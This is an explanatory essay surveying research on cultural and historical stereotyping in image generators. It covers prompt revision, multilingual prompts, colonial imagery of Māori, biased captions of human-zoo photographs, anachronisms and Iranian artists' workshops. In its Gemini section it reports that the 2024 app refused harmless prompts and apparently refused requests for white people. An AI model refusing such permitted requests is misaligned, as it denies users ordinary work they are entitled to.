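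The flattening score counts words, so equal scores don't necessarily mean equal harm. A chalet in a picture of a Swiss office is silly but mostly flattering, whereas pyramids behind an Egyptian jogger suggest that antiquity is the only interesting thing about Egypt. The pyramids also fit the pattern that the literary scholar Edward Said criticised in *Orientalism*, in which Western writers reduced the region to a few fixed, exotic images. Urman and colleagues judged for themselves which words were stereotypes, and they acknowledge that people from the places concerned might judge differently.

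### Testing whether revision changes the pictures

An image model might have added pyramids to the Egyptian scene without any help from the revised prompt. In the three commercial systems, places with more heavily marked prompts also tended to have more heavily marked pictures, but that correlation could arise if both models had learned the same stereotypes. Urman and colleagues therefore gave GPT-Image-1.5's revised prompts and the original prompts to two open image models without a revision step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2. They used only the four places with English prompts, to keep the language constant. A vision-language model then described every picture, and they counted the words in the descriptions. These are some of the results for FLUX.2:

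| Place | Word in the description | Original prompts | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | rain | 0% | 8.8% |
| Australia | desert | 0% | 14.3% |
| India | kurta | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| United States | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |

Only the prompt differed within each pair, so the increases are good evidence that revision can cause stereotyped pictures. SDXL also produced many more Union Jacks from the revised prompts. India was a partial exception because the image models already produced bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, though revision added marigolds, rangoli and the Taj Mahal.

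The scores for these pictures are harder to interpret than the word counts. Markedness rose significantly for all four places in FLUX.2 and for three in SDXL. But the largest typical rise in FLUX.2 was for the United States (0.084) and the smallest was for India (0.033). A long revision adds arbitrary details, which make two pictures less alike whether or not they are cultural. Flattening rose most for the United Kingdom, by 34% in SDXL and 52% in FLUX.2. Some of the pictures' flattening scores exceed 1, which a mean of two shares cannot do. They are probably sums, in which case the percentages still hold but the scores can't be compared with those for the revised prompts.

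A language model may also influence FLUX.2 more than the test assumes. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of FLUX.2 among systems in which a language model interprets the prompt under hidden instructions from the developer, called a system prompt. The paper compared eight open image models on 1,024 prompts about people in various occupations. The four that used a language model this way produced pictures with a more uneven mix of gender, age, ethnicity and appearance than the four with older text encoders.

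Those two groups of models differ in other ways too, so Park and colleagues also removed the system prompt and kept the rest of the model the same. Removing it weakened the association between neutral job titles and gender in the text embeddings. A stereotype can therefore enter during text processing even when the system produces no revised prompt for an auditor to read.

Urman and colleagues added a smaller test on Switzerland to see whether their result holds outside the English-speaking countries. They compared pictures from three kinds of prompt: translations into German, French or Italian, English prompts ending in "in Switzerland", and revisions of those English prompts. Revision introduced fondue and lederhosen, although lederhosen are more Bavarian and Austrian than Swiss. The words that distinguished the translated prompts were mostly unrelated to Swiss culture, such as "billboard"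 and "stovetop". They did not run a causal test on the other 24 pairings, including those for Egypt, Mexico and Finland.

A more direct test was possible for Imagen. Urman and colleagues describe its prompt revision as outside their control, but Google let developers on Vertex AI switch it off for the same version of Imagen 4. Comparing pictures made with and without revision would have shown its effect in a system that people were using. That test is probably no longer possible, since Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gave August 17, 2026 as the earliest date for shutting down all Imagen models.

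OpenAI's systems change just as quickly. OpenAI recommended GPT-Image-1.5 to developers who had to move away from DALL·E 3. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in June 2026 that it would remove GPT-Image-1.5 from its API on December 1. Auditors also depend on companies for access to the revised prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system, but around March 2026 it began returning an empty field in place of the revised prompt.

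### People of 206 nationalities

Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro, Google's newer image generator, for pictures of people of 206 nationalities in five situations: cooking at home, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. Of the 2,060 pictures, 28.4% showed somebody in clothes that looked traditional. The share was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa, 65.0% for South Asia and 53.3% for low-income countries.

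Alsudais had no data on how often people in each country wear such clothes. Many Saudi men wear a thobe, a long robe, every day, so a picture of a Saudi cook in a thobe may be accurate, but a thobe is less plausible on a soccer player. In the pictures of jogging and soccer, 15.9% showed clothes that were impractical for the activity, and the rate was higher for the newer Gemini (18.2%) than for DALL·E 3 (13.6%). These pictures are stronger evidence of stereotyping than the overall figure, although each combination of country, activity and system had only one picture.

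Prompt revision also seems to contribute to cultural stereotypes. For a prompt about a Saudi couple cooking at home, the revision specified traditional dress, a traditional dish and geometric patterns in the kitchen. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the DALL·E 3 revisions that led to pictures with traditional dress and in 16.6% of the others.

However, that comparison combines the five activities. The word appeared in 88.5% of the revisions about cooking, where it may often describe the food, but in only about 1% of those about working on a laptop. Cooking also produced the most traditional dress, so the word and the clothes could be correlated across the whole set even if the word had no effect on the clothes. A comparison within each activity would be fairer. The word also does not account for all of the traditional dress. It appeared in only 4.3% of the soccer revisions, but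 23.3% of the soccer pictures from the two systems showed traditional dress. Some revisions produced traditional dress with other wording. One asked for people "dressed appropriately for the sport, while also reflecting their cultural context", and the result showed them in impractical traditional clothes.

### German people in Finnish forests

WORLDVIEW always names a place that goes with the language of the prompt. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, tested what happens when the two conflict, as when someone asks in Finnish for a photo of a German person. They wrote prompts for people of 171 cultural identities, and native speakers translated them from English into 13 other languages. Seven open image models then produced the pictures. The score for each picture compares its embedding with two averages:

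score = cos(picture, average for the identity) − cos(picture, average for the language)

The first average comes from pictures of German people requested in any language, and the second from pictures of people of any identity requested in Finnish. A positive score means the picture follows the meaning of the prompt more than its language, and a negative score means the reverse.

Six of the seven models had a negative average. The exception was AltDiffusion, a multilingual model, and even it tended to follow the language for prompts in Hindi, Amharic or Finnish, which it was not explicitly trained on. The other six each showed a "strong" tendency to follow the language in at least two languages. But Holtermann and colleagues define "strong" as the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so some combinations had to qualify however small the effect was.

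Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, and more than 68% of one Stable Diffusion model's pictures from Finnish prompts contained trees. Other effects look more like errors than stereotypes. Nearly a quarter of the pictures that Kandinsky 2.1 made from Chinese prompts had descriptions that mentioned blood.

DALL·E 3 and Imagen avoided this problem by translating every prompt into English before the image model received it. A Finnish-language prompt for a German lawyer would probably have produced fewer pine trees than in an open model, but a prompt for a Finnish lawyer might still have produced them because the revision added them. GPT-Image-1.5 left about half of its revisions in other languages, so both the prompt's language and the revision could add stereotypes to its pictures.

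Holtermann and colleagues suggest that the prompt's language should affect the picture for a prompt such as "house of the president", which refers to a different building in each country, but not for "a medieval knight". In some models, the language has too little effect. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Where Culture Fades* that pictures often come out culturally neutral or English-looking whatever the language, and argue that the models contain the cultural knowledge but don't use it.

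### Writing better revisions

Changing the instructions for a language model takes far fewer resources than retraining an image model. Park and colleagues had the language model write new instructions for each prompt, telling it to keep what the user had specified and vary the rest. "A male art teacher" stayed male, but his age and ethnicity could change. This reduced the demographic skew, while scores on a general test of how well pictures match their prompts barely changed (from 0.877 to 0.874 for Qwen-Image). The same method might sometimes place a Finnish lawyer in a summer scene or a city office, though Park and colleagues tested only the characteristics of people.

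*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes an open image generator, argues for a stricter standard in which a prompt reviser should translate the user's intent and never do worse than leaving the prompt unchanged. DALL·E 3 clearly fell short of this when it added the Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree to a request for an opposition politician in Australia.

Applying the standard to millions of prompts requires an automatic way to judge what is worse, and common measures may give stereotyped pictures higher scores. Alsudais scored the pictures of the 206 nationalities with CLIP and two other models that estimate how well a picture matches its prompt. All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress, although the prompts had only named a country. When Alsudais removed the country's name from the prompt, the other two models gave higher average scores to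 pictures without traditional dress, but CLIP did not. The pictures with and without traditional dress came from different mixes of countries, so it is uncertain how much the dress itself affected the scores. Still, a developer who used such scores to check revised prompts could mistake the addition of traditional dress for an improvement.

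## Pictures of the past: colonial scenes and misplaced people

The WORLDVIEW prompts named a place but no date. Adding a date makes the request harder, because the generator has to leave out things that did not exist yet and include things that have since disappeared. Nobody alive has seen the 1700s, so a picture of that period can look right to almost everyone and still be wrong. This makes historical scenes a good test of contextual knowledge. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) notes that AI-made historical content has flooded social media, including fake photographs of victims of Nazi concentration camps.

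### Sora's New Zealand

Olli Hellmann, a political scientist at the University of Waikato, used OpenAI's Sora to make pictures of Aotearoa New Zealand set between the 1700s and the 1860s. *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias* (Hellmann, 2025) explains that the prompts were deliberately open-ended, to show what the model would add by default. The same prompt gave nearly identical pictures each time. Hellmann interpreted the pictures by comparing them with older images. The article describes two examples in detail but doesn't say how many pictures were made in total.

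According to Scimex's *Colonial bias found in AI-generated images of Aotearoa*, the images show Māori life before colonisation as unchanging, and colonisation as peaceful and consensual. The prompt "New Zealand in the 1700s" produced a steep, forested valley in golden light, with a few Māori figures as decoration but no food gardens or pā (fortified Māori settlements). "A Māori in the 1860s" produced a sepia studio portrait of a dignified man in a cloak. In other scenes, Captain Cook appeared as a calm bringer of civilisation.

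Hellmann traces the valley to 19th-century settler painting, such as John Gully's Romantic landscapes. These paintings made the land look pristine and unclaimed, which helped to justify taking it. The portrait resembles a carte de visite, a small photograph mounted on card. European photographers usually staged these portraits and supplied props to make the sitter look like an "authentic native". Sora's version gives no sign that many Māori spent the 1860s resisting colonial forces trying to confiscate their land.

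The link to Gully is plausible, but generators also tend to make attractive landscapes, so the prompt "Norway in the 1700s" might produce an empty valley at sunset too. If it produced farms and churches instead, settler painting would be a more likely explanation for the empty valley. The calm in the picture of Captain Cook may also have another cause. Laba and Parmelee studied 200 generated pictures of the Russia–Ukraine war, made from 23 prompts, and found that the systems tended to sanitise it, although no colonial painter influenced how that war looks. Whatever its cause, the calm is misleading, because Cook's men shot several Māori within days of landing in 1769.

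The portrait is stronger evidence because it matches a particular kind of photograph. A prompt for a Scottish settler in the 1860s might well produce sepia too, but settlers could usually choose how they looked in a portrait. A model that learns Māori portraits from cartes de visite also learns the European photographers' choices.

Hellmann thinks Sora's training data very likely included digital archives and museum collections, though outsiders can't check. *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI* found that many of Stable Diffusion's pictures, especially those about immigration and citizenship, looked as if they came from the 1800s or 1900s, and it suggests expired copyright as one reason. If so, colonial pictures are more likely to end up in training data than later art that criticises them, because anyone may copy the colonial pictures while much of the later art is still in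 copyright.

Hellmann warns that pictures of peaceful colonisation may make Māori claims for redress seem less urgent, including those before the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown. No one has tested whether such pictures change people's opinions. Hellmann is cautious about technical remedies because a filter that blocks offensive pictures, for example, could also remove truthful pictures of colonial violence.

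### Captions for colonial photographs

Colonial pictures often appear in online archives without critical explanation. In *‘We can see a savage’*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) tested how Midjourney, an image generator that can also describe pictures, captions some of the worst of them. They chose photographs of "human zoos", exhibitions in Europe and the United States that put colonised people on display, mostly between the 1880s and the 1930s. Organisers had kidnapped some of these people. In July 2024 the researchers submitted 134 photographs to Midjourney. Its moderation filters rejected 34, and it wrote 20 captions for each of the other 100.

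| Harm | Captions out of 2,000 | What counted, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | 1,090 (54.5%) | Naming the wrong people, or calling their clothes rags |
| Essentialism | 832 (41.6%) | "Tribal", or loincloths that were not in the picture |
| Othering | 568 (28.4%) | "Savages", "exotic" |
| Infantilisation | 535 (26.8%) | Describing adults as children |
| Dehumanisation | 221 (11.1%) | Describing people as animals or objects |

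About a tenth of the captions had at least three of these harms. One photograph, from the Brussels World's Fair of 1958, shows a white crowd feeding a Congolese girl over a fence, and one caption presented the scene as inclusive. Another photograph shows Ludwig Heck, the director of Berlin Zoo, with Sara Kaba people he had helped kidnap. Midjourney identified him as the Confederate general Robert E. Lee.

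Much of the "cultural erasure" is a lack of contextual knowledge. A photograph doesn't show that somebody was kidnapped, and a system that processes only the pixels may mistake a forced performance for a festival. But missing information doesn't excuse captions that describe people as monkeys. Those captions repeat what newspapers and organisers said at the time.

The percentages are less reliable than the examples. Only one researcher coded the captions, and the scheme, which all six had agreed on, counted words as broad as "African" and "traditional" as essentialism. The tool also made errors with no obvious colonial source, such as describing people as "a great cucumber". Captions for photographs of white visitors to the same fairs would have shown how much of the problem was the tool's general unreliability.

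Such captions can also affect new pictures. Some contained phrases and settings that people use in Midjourney prompts. If a user enters a caption about "savages" as a prompt, the next picture is based on the colonial description rather than the photograph.

### Thirty thousand pictures of everyday life

Hellmann and Alenichev's team chose subjects where they expected colonial bias. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić studied ordinary activities, such as cooking dinner or listening to music, with the prompt "A person [activity] in the [time period]". They combined 100 activities with ten periods (the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st, and five decades of the 20th century). Three open models, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, each made ten pictures for every combination, or 30,000 in all.

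They first tested whether the date influenced the pictures' visual style. A classifier sorted the pictures into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs, with black-and-white and sepia photographs counted separately as monochrome. The table gives the most common style in each period and its share of the pictures.

| Period | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
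| 17th century | Painting, 90% | Painting, 88% | Engraving, 95% |
| 19th century | Painting, 60% | Painting, 66% | Engraving, 63% |
| 1930s | Monochrome, 79% | Monochrome, 81% | Monochrome, 75% |
| 1950s | Monochrome, 51% | Monochrome, 55% | Monochrome, 68% |
| 1970s | Photograph, 93% | Photograph, 87% | Photograph, 35% |

None of the prompts mentioned a style. The models reproduce the look of the pictures that survive from each period. This is a reasonable guess at what a user wants but a poor guide to what people at the time saw, since people in the 1930s, for example, saw the world in colour. Sora's sepia portrait fits this pattern, which is another reason not to treat the sepia itself as evidence of colonial bias.

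The researchers then asked SDXL for "a photorealistic image" and told it to avoid black and white. The 17th-century pictures were still 85% engravings. Pictures of the 1930s changed from mostly monochrome photographs to mostly paintings. For the 21st century, the share of illustrations unexpectedly rose from 85% to 92%. The classifier may have mistaken some glossy generated photographs for illustrations, since it was trained on WikiArt images and was right 86% of the time on those.

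### Headphones in the 18th century

The second test looked for anachronisms. For each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o listed modern things that might wrongly appear, wrote a yes-or-no question about each, and then answered the questions for every picture. Stable Diffusion 3 had the most errors, with at least one anachronism in about 15% of its pictures of the 17th and 18th centuries and 25% of those of the 1930s. FLUX.1's rate was 12–13% across the centuries, and SDXL's was below 5%. The anachronisms included headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s.

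The activity in a prompt often seems to have influenced the picture more than the date did. GPT-4o found modern ironing equipment in all ten of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of someone ironing in the 17th century, presumably because most of the training pictures associated with "ironing" show an electric iron. SDXL may have avoided such errors partly because it imitated old engravings so closely, in which case its stereotyped style made its content more accurate.

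De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić checked GPT-4o's answers against the majority view of three people on each of 680 pictures. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 72% of them, which they describe as well above chance. Whether it is depends on how often GPT-4o and the human majority each flagged a picture. If each had flagged a random fifth of the pictures, they would have agreed on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The rates based on GPT-4o's answers are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how many pictures contain an error.

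A later test suggests that GPT-4o sometimes detects a modern object in a historical scene without recognising that it is out of place. In *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) edited modern objects into 1,600 real photographs taken in eight countries between 1870 and 1929. They asked models whether the object was there and whether the scene fitted its time and place. When GPT-4o had correctly identified the object, it still accepted the scene as historically consistent 26% of the time, compared with 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11% for the human comparison group. Traffic cones were especially hard across all 18 models, which usually detected the cones but rejected only a fifth of the scenes that contained them.

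De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić partly avoided this weakness by asking about specific objects rather than the whole scene. But GPT-4o had to list each object in advance. A model that doesn't flag a traffic cone as out of place in 1900 is unlikely to list one, so the method probably misses the less obvious anachronisms.

### A baseline from a language model

The third test used a face classifier to estimate the gender and race of the people in the pictures, then compared the results with GPT-4o's estimate of a plausible breakdown for each activity and period. The score is the difference between the two. If GPT-4o estimates that 70% of cooks in some century were women, and women make up 30% of the generated cooks, then women are under-represented by 40 percentage points. If the true figure was 50%, the gap is only 20 points, so any error in GPT-4o's estimate directly changes the score.

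By this measure, FLUX.1 showed too many men even in cooking, where GPT-4o predicted mostly women until the 20th century. In education, it showed too many women in the 17th and 18th centuries. All three models generally showed too many white people, though less so for the 21st century. Depictions of non-white people, however, rose sharply for religion and agriculture.

The baseline is questionable because GPT-4o gave percentages without citing censuses or other records, and no historian checked them. The instructions were to estimate global figures, so the expected 17th-century farmer is an average across countries such as China, Peru and France. The list of races in the instructions included "Asian" as well as "East Asian" and "Southeast Asian", but lacked the Latino category used by the face classifier. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić call the baseline a coarse approximation and say it can't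 replace expert knowledge.

Some results can be judged without a baseline. SDXL's 1,000 pictures of the 17th century showed about 930 men and 70 women, although the activities included washing laundry, cooking dinner and embracing a child. About half the people alive at the time were women, and no reasonable estimate would put men at 93% of the people doing these activities.

### Gemini in February 2024

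Instructions to show more varied people can correct a default like SDXL's, but they can also make historical images inaccurate. In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users who asked for historical figures got Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. The app also seemed to refuse requests for white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped the app from making pictures of people.

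In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan writes that the company wanted the app to work well for users all over the world. It had therefore tuned the feature so that a request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, would produce a range of people. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The app had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan doesn't say how the tuning worked. Hidden instructions to a language model that rewrites prompts could have had this effect without any change to the image model.

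Raghavan promised extensive testing before pictures of people returned. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff to expect new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing, including attempts to provoke failures, according to Michigan Public (2024). These measures change how Google checks a product, but neither statement explains how a system would learn when showing a range of people is appropriate. Google later brought the feature back.

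An image generator that makes every doctor a white man leaves out people who exist, while one that puts Black soldiers in Nazi uniform hides the regime's persecution of Black people. Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024) considers generated pictures of Black slave owners and colonisers, and suggests that they would please people who want to blame slavery on Africans. Adding diversity could therefore harm the group it was meant to include. Making every European scene white would also be inaccurate, because who should appear depends on the army and the year. West African soldiers, for example, fought in the French army in the First World War.

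*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* measured this problem with 756 combinations of a historical event and a role, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States. Its main accuracy measure compares which of seven racial groups appear in a picture with what Wikipedia implies about the event. For DALL·E 3, accuracy fell from 64.9% with a plain prompt to about 56.5% with either of two instructions to diversify. The plain prompt already produced pictures with about 1.3 too many racial groups on average, and the instructions raised this to two or more.

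Some of the excess may come from the face classifier, which can add a group by misreading one face in a crowd. Accuracy also fell partly because one of the instructions told DALL·E 3 to assume that anyone could have had the role, whatever their skin colour, and a model that follows this instruction has to ignore history. When a language model first looked up the facts on Wikipedia, accuracy rose to about 69%, higher than with plain prompts. This is encouraging, although the answers in the test also came from Wikipedia.

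### Accurate to what?

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić describe a dilemma in which correcting past exclusions can distort history, while reproducing past inequalities can reinforce them. But an unequal record is different from an unequal past. A historical picture can be accurate to the surviving images and documents, or to the past itself, including what nobody recorded or only outsiders did. It can also be fair to people today, who have to live with how others picture their ancestors. Hellmann's prompt "a Māori in the 1860s" shows how much these standards can differ.

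Sora's portrait matches the record well. It looks like the photographs that European studios made, and a specialist could check the cloak and the printing process against surviving examples. But a user who wants that accuracy hardly needs a generator, because a museum can show an original carte de visite with a note about who took it and who supplied the props.

A single portrait of a Māori person in a cloak is neither historically right nor wrong, because some Māori did sit for photographers in cloaks. The problem is getting nearly the same picture every time from the same prompt. A fair sample of Māori life in the 1860s would include people growing food, going to church, defending a pā, and setting type for the Māori King movement's newspaper. Many would be women or children, and some would wear European clothes. Judging how common each scene should be would require Māori-language writing,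 oral history and archaeology as well as photographs. Even then, the answer would be a range, whereas GPT-4o gives a single percentage.

Greater historical accuracy can't settle every question of fairness to people today. Many Māori in old portraits have moko, facial tattoos that express a particular person's ancestry and standing. Copying a real moko takes something personal, while inventing one gives the person depicted a meaningless or false ancestry. A picture may be more objectionable the more closely its moko match those in photographs. Scenes of armed resistance would correct the myth of peaceful colonisation, but if they became the default, they could reinforce the stereotype of the violent native.

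Hellmann calls the definition of fair representation a political question. People from the community being depicted can at least set the criteria. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) took this approach to pictures of objects such as the mridangam, a South Indian drum, and the kasavu saree from Kerala. Few of the pictures from five models met the communities' standards. GPT-Image-1 produced the most that did, and FLUX.1-dev produced none. A rubric for pictures of the 1860s would be harder to write, because Māori communities may disagree about which scenes to show and whether a machine should portray ancestors at all.

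The use determines which standard should come first, as with Baroque gender roles. A school resource about the 1860s should also mark what is guesswork, and a company that wants a decorative picture has no good reason to use an invented moko. *Visual Reconstruction as Memory Negotiation* (2026) proposes a method for oral history, where often no photograph exists. The storyteller criticises each generated picture and asks for changes, and the project keeps the earlier versions and a record of the disagreements so that nobody mistakes the last picture for a photograph of what happened.

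## Artists of the Persian Gulf test image generators

In the oral-history project, people correct generated pictures of their own memories. An artist's picture has to satisfy more people, including curators and historians who decide what it means and whether to exhibit it. For *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World*, Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues (2024) therefore paired three artists with three experts and asked what image generators could do for art from the Persian Gulf. Three of the paper's seven authors work for Google, which makes such generators.

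Two of the artists were Iranian, and the third was of Armenian descent (Armenians are a minority in Iran). The experts were a historian of Iranian art, a historian of Islamic architecture and the Iran curator at a large British museum. The study is named after the Gulf, but most of what the participants made and discussed was about Iran.

The project took eight weeks, according to a second paper about it, *AI and Non-Western Art Worlds* (2025). In an opening workshop, artists and experts developed ideas in pairs. The artists then experimented with any tools they liked, including Midjourney, DALL·E, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept logs and videos of the process. They could consult the experts along the way, and everyone met again to discuss the results.

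### Art worlds

The method comes from the sociologist Howard Becker, who argued in *Art Worlds* (1982) that networks of people, not lone geniuses, produce art. He called such a network an art world. Critics, curators, suppliers, administrators and audiences affect what artists make. For a carpet, the art world might include dyers, weavers, dealers, museum staff and buyers whose taste the weavers have to guess.

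Most tests of image generators measure whether a picture matches its prompt or how much people like it. Qadri and colleagues also want to know how informed people would receive it, because a picture that its maker finds beautiful may show a culture in an old and unwelcome way that a historian would recognise. Mirowski and Qadri (2025) also argue in *Dialogues Between Technologists and the Art Worlds* that a new tool is likely to affect everyone in an art world, so a study that consults only artists will miss some of its effects.

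The workshops could only approximate this reception. The experts were invited collaborators, and the study did not show the works to a paying public. In Iran, an art world also includes officials who can close an exhibition, and nobody in the workshops had that role.

### One character from three archives

One artist wanted to create a female Iranian character and discussed with the curator how existing datasets represent Iranian women. Both saw limits in museum collections and in painting from the Qajar dynasty, which ruled Iran until 1925, so the artist built three models from different sources.

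The first model was trained on Instagram photographs of women today. The curator and the artist recognised that Instagram also excludes people, since it may favour those who fit certain norms. For the second model, the artist used old photographs from the Qajar Women's World Archive, which the curator called a "counter archive" because it shows the period from women's perspective. The third was trained on traditional Iranian paintings. The artist then linked the models in a loop and refined the character over repeated rounds.

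Others have described the problem this artist was trying to avoid. *The Algorithmic Canon and the Politics of Non-Western Visibility*, a conference paper about Qajar painting, argues that databases built largely from Euro-American collections often present such works without their cultural and historical context. In 1854 Photography's *Nouf Aljowaysir highlights AI's shortcomings in the SWANA region*, the artist makes a similar complaint about archives of Southwest Asia and North Africa, and prefers to work slowly and on a small scale.

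Choosing three archives by hand lets the artist know what each source is and ask whom it leaves out, but it doesn't remove bias. Poor and rural women, for example, could be scarce in all three. Qadri and colleagues don't report how many pictures each model was trained on or compare the character with one from an unmodified generator, so it is unclear how much each archive contributed. If the artist fine-tuned existing generators, which the organisers encouraged, the character also reflects what those generators had learned from the web.

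### "Woman, Life, Freedom" on a carpet

Another artist changed plans after hearing two experts describe Persianness in the first workshop. The curator explained how the West had imagined it through certain artefacts and a particular historical period. The art historian described it from inside the country, through everyday life and resistance. The artist decided to combine the two views by putting protest slogans on historical carpets and ceramics. One slogan was "Woman, Life, Freedom", which protesters across Iran chanted after Mahsa Amini died in police custody in 2022.

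The artist liked how the results looked. The graffiti seemed woven into the carpets, and it blended into the patterns on the ceramics. But the lettering was "gibberish" and "wasn't communicating anything language-wise".

The experts connected this to pseudo-calligraphy, the imitation of Arabic writing in Byzantine and Renaissance art. Gentile da Fabriano, for example, decorated the Virgin's halo with shapes that look like Arabic letters but can't be read. Painters like him copied the look of the script from imported goods. It also reminded the curator of 19th-century Orientalist painters, who filled in the writing on carpets with "squiggle, squiggle, squiggle".

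Image generators of the time garbled English too, as the participants knew, so the error doesn't show that the developers treated Persian as decoration. Showing that the tool handled Persian worse than English would have required a comparison with matching carpets that had English slogans. The historical comparison is more useful for explaining how the error changes the work. An English speaker notices a misspelt English sign immediately, but a gallery visitor who can't read Persian would probably see a finished carpet with attractive writing and not notice that a protest had become ornament.

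The artist saw that if a generator continues an old pattern of misrepresentation, an artist can "point it against itself" by making the false script the subject of the work. This convinced the experts that generators had some radical potential, though the architectural historian still warned that the tools could narrow people's imagination. The approach works only if the audience knows the text is false, so they might need a label or a Persian-speaking guide to explain this.

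### Can newer generators write Persian?

Text in generated pictures has improved a great deal since the study. In Meow Apps' *AI Image Model Comparison* (2026), a developer's own ongoing test, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was the only model compared in December 2026 that still got words wrong. Persian is harder than English, though, because it uses the Arabic script, in which letters join and change shape depending on their position in a word. *Persian Pixel* (2026) explains that to draw such scripts correctly, software needs a shaping engine, which works out these forms and places the marks above and below the letters. A generator that draws text directly as pixels has to learn all this from examples.

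*MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026) includes the comparison with English that was missing from the carpet test. It used 300 poster designs, each in 12 languages, with only the words changed. It tested how well 12 systems could edit the text, for instance by replacing or moving a word. A vision-language model scored the results from 0 to 5, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of native speakers. Script fidelity, in the last column, covers errors such as missing marks or letters in reverse order.

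| Language on the poster | Average score | Loss in text accuracy compared with English | Loss in script fidelity compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.98 | – | – |
| Spanish | 2.80 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Chinese | 2.68 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Arabic | 2.20 | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| Hebrew | 2.13 | 1.17 | 1.55 |

These averages include some weak systems. Google's Nano Banana 2 did much better, scoring 4.69 for text accuracy across all languages. Its overall score averaged only 0.10 lower in the other eleven languages than in English, but that average could include a drop of about one point in Arabic alone.

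The other evidence on the newest models is weaker. Google's *How to use Nano Banana Pro, like a Pro!* (2025) claims more accurate Arabic but gives no error rate. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 renders Arabic as crisply as English, though the writer doubts the model's reported 99% accuracy for text in general. Crisp lettering also doesn't guarantee correct spelling. *UltraText Bench* (2026), a newer and more demanding test of text in images, covers only English and Chinese.

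None of these sources reports results for Persian, which adds four letters to the Arabic alphabet. One of those letters, *gāf*, occurs in *zendegi*, the word for "life" in the slogan, so a generator that writes Arabic well may not write Persian well. The best current generators can probably write the slogan correctly in plain letters, but that is a guess based on their results in other languages.

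Calligraphy is harder to check because models that read images have trouble with it too. *DuwatBench* (2026) found that these models were best at reading Naskh and Ruq'ah, two styles that dominate modern Arabic documents. Results for Nasta'liq, the classic style of Persian poetry, varied widely from model to model. In *When Models Misread Ink*, Abtahi, Maksud and Shahid (2026) asked 12 models to sort 1,195 pieces of calligraphy into six styles. The best model was right 60.9% of the time, and eight of the 12 defaulted to the same style, Thuluth. GPT-4o chose it for 52.9% of the images, although only 18.1% were in Thuluth.

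Better text doesn't help artists who can't use the tool. rgb.ir's *GPT Image 2*, a reference page that covers access from Iran, reports that a check in August 2026 did not find Iran on OpenAI's list of supported countries for its developer interface. Becker's art world includes suppliers, and OpenAI, as a supplier, offers artists in Iran no official access to the model through that interface.

### An open library or the right to stay unknown

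The artist who built the three models proposed a "decentralized library", similar to Wikipedia, as a source of training data. Anyone could add missing material or correct mistakes. The case for this is strong where errors come from ignorance, because someone who knows Qajar dress could spot and fix a wrong caption that an engineer would miss.

An open library has drawbacks too. It could still favor Western art, as Wikipedia does. Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, yet it covers the Western canon far more fully than notable art from elsewhere. Volunteers would also be working unpaid for any company that trained on the library, much as the aesthetic filter draws on artists who may lose commissions to generators. Some pictures could put people at risk. Photographs of women without headscarves are ordinary on Instagram, but Iranian authorities have prosecuted women over them.

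The art historian questioned the goal itself, saying "maybe it's OK for Iran to have these secrets", and asked why technology should know this complicated country "through and through". The historian worried that more data about Iran might serve the same institutions that had marginalised its people. Building on this idea, a third artist suggested libraries "by us for us", which only certain people could use and whose data would stay where it was. The artist added that inclusion and open access are not good in themselves, and that it matters who sets the terms.

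The Martinican writer Édouard Glissant defended a similar idea as a "right to opacity", meaning that people need not make themselves fully understandable to others. On this view, even a generator that depicted Iran perfectly would be objectionable if it had learned from material that Iranians wanted to keep to themselves, so improving accuracy alone would not resolve the objection.

Refusal also has a drawback, because a generator will produce pictures of Iran anyway, using whatever is still available, such as museum scans, travel photographs and Orientalist paintings. Keeping an archive closed can protect its contents, but it won't prevent stereotypes of Iranians and may make them harder to correct.

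Some groups are harmed by being unknown. For *Back to the Communities* (2025), Kiden, Peter and colleagues held workshops on image generators with people from many countries. A participant from Myanmar had tried "almost every AI platform" to make pictures related to Rohingya culture, but the results showed something very different. Iran's famous carpets, poetry and films keep it visible without image generators, while the Rohingya, whom Myanmar's army drove from their homes in large numbers, have much less to keep them visible.

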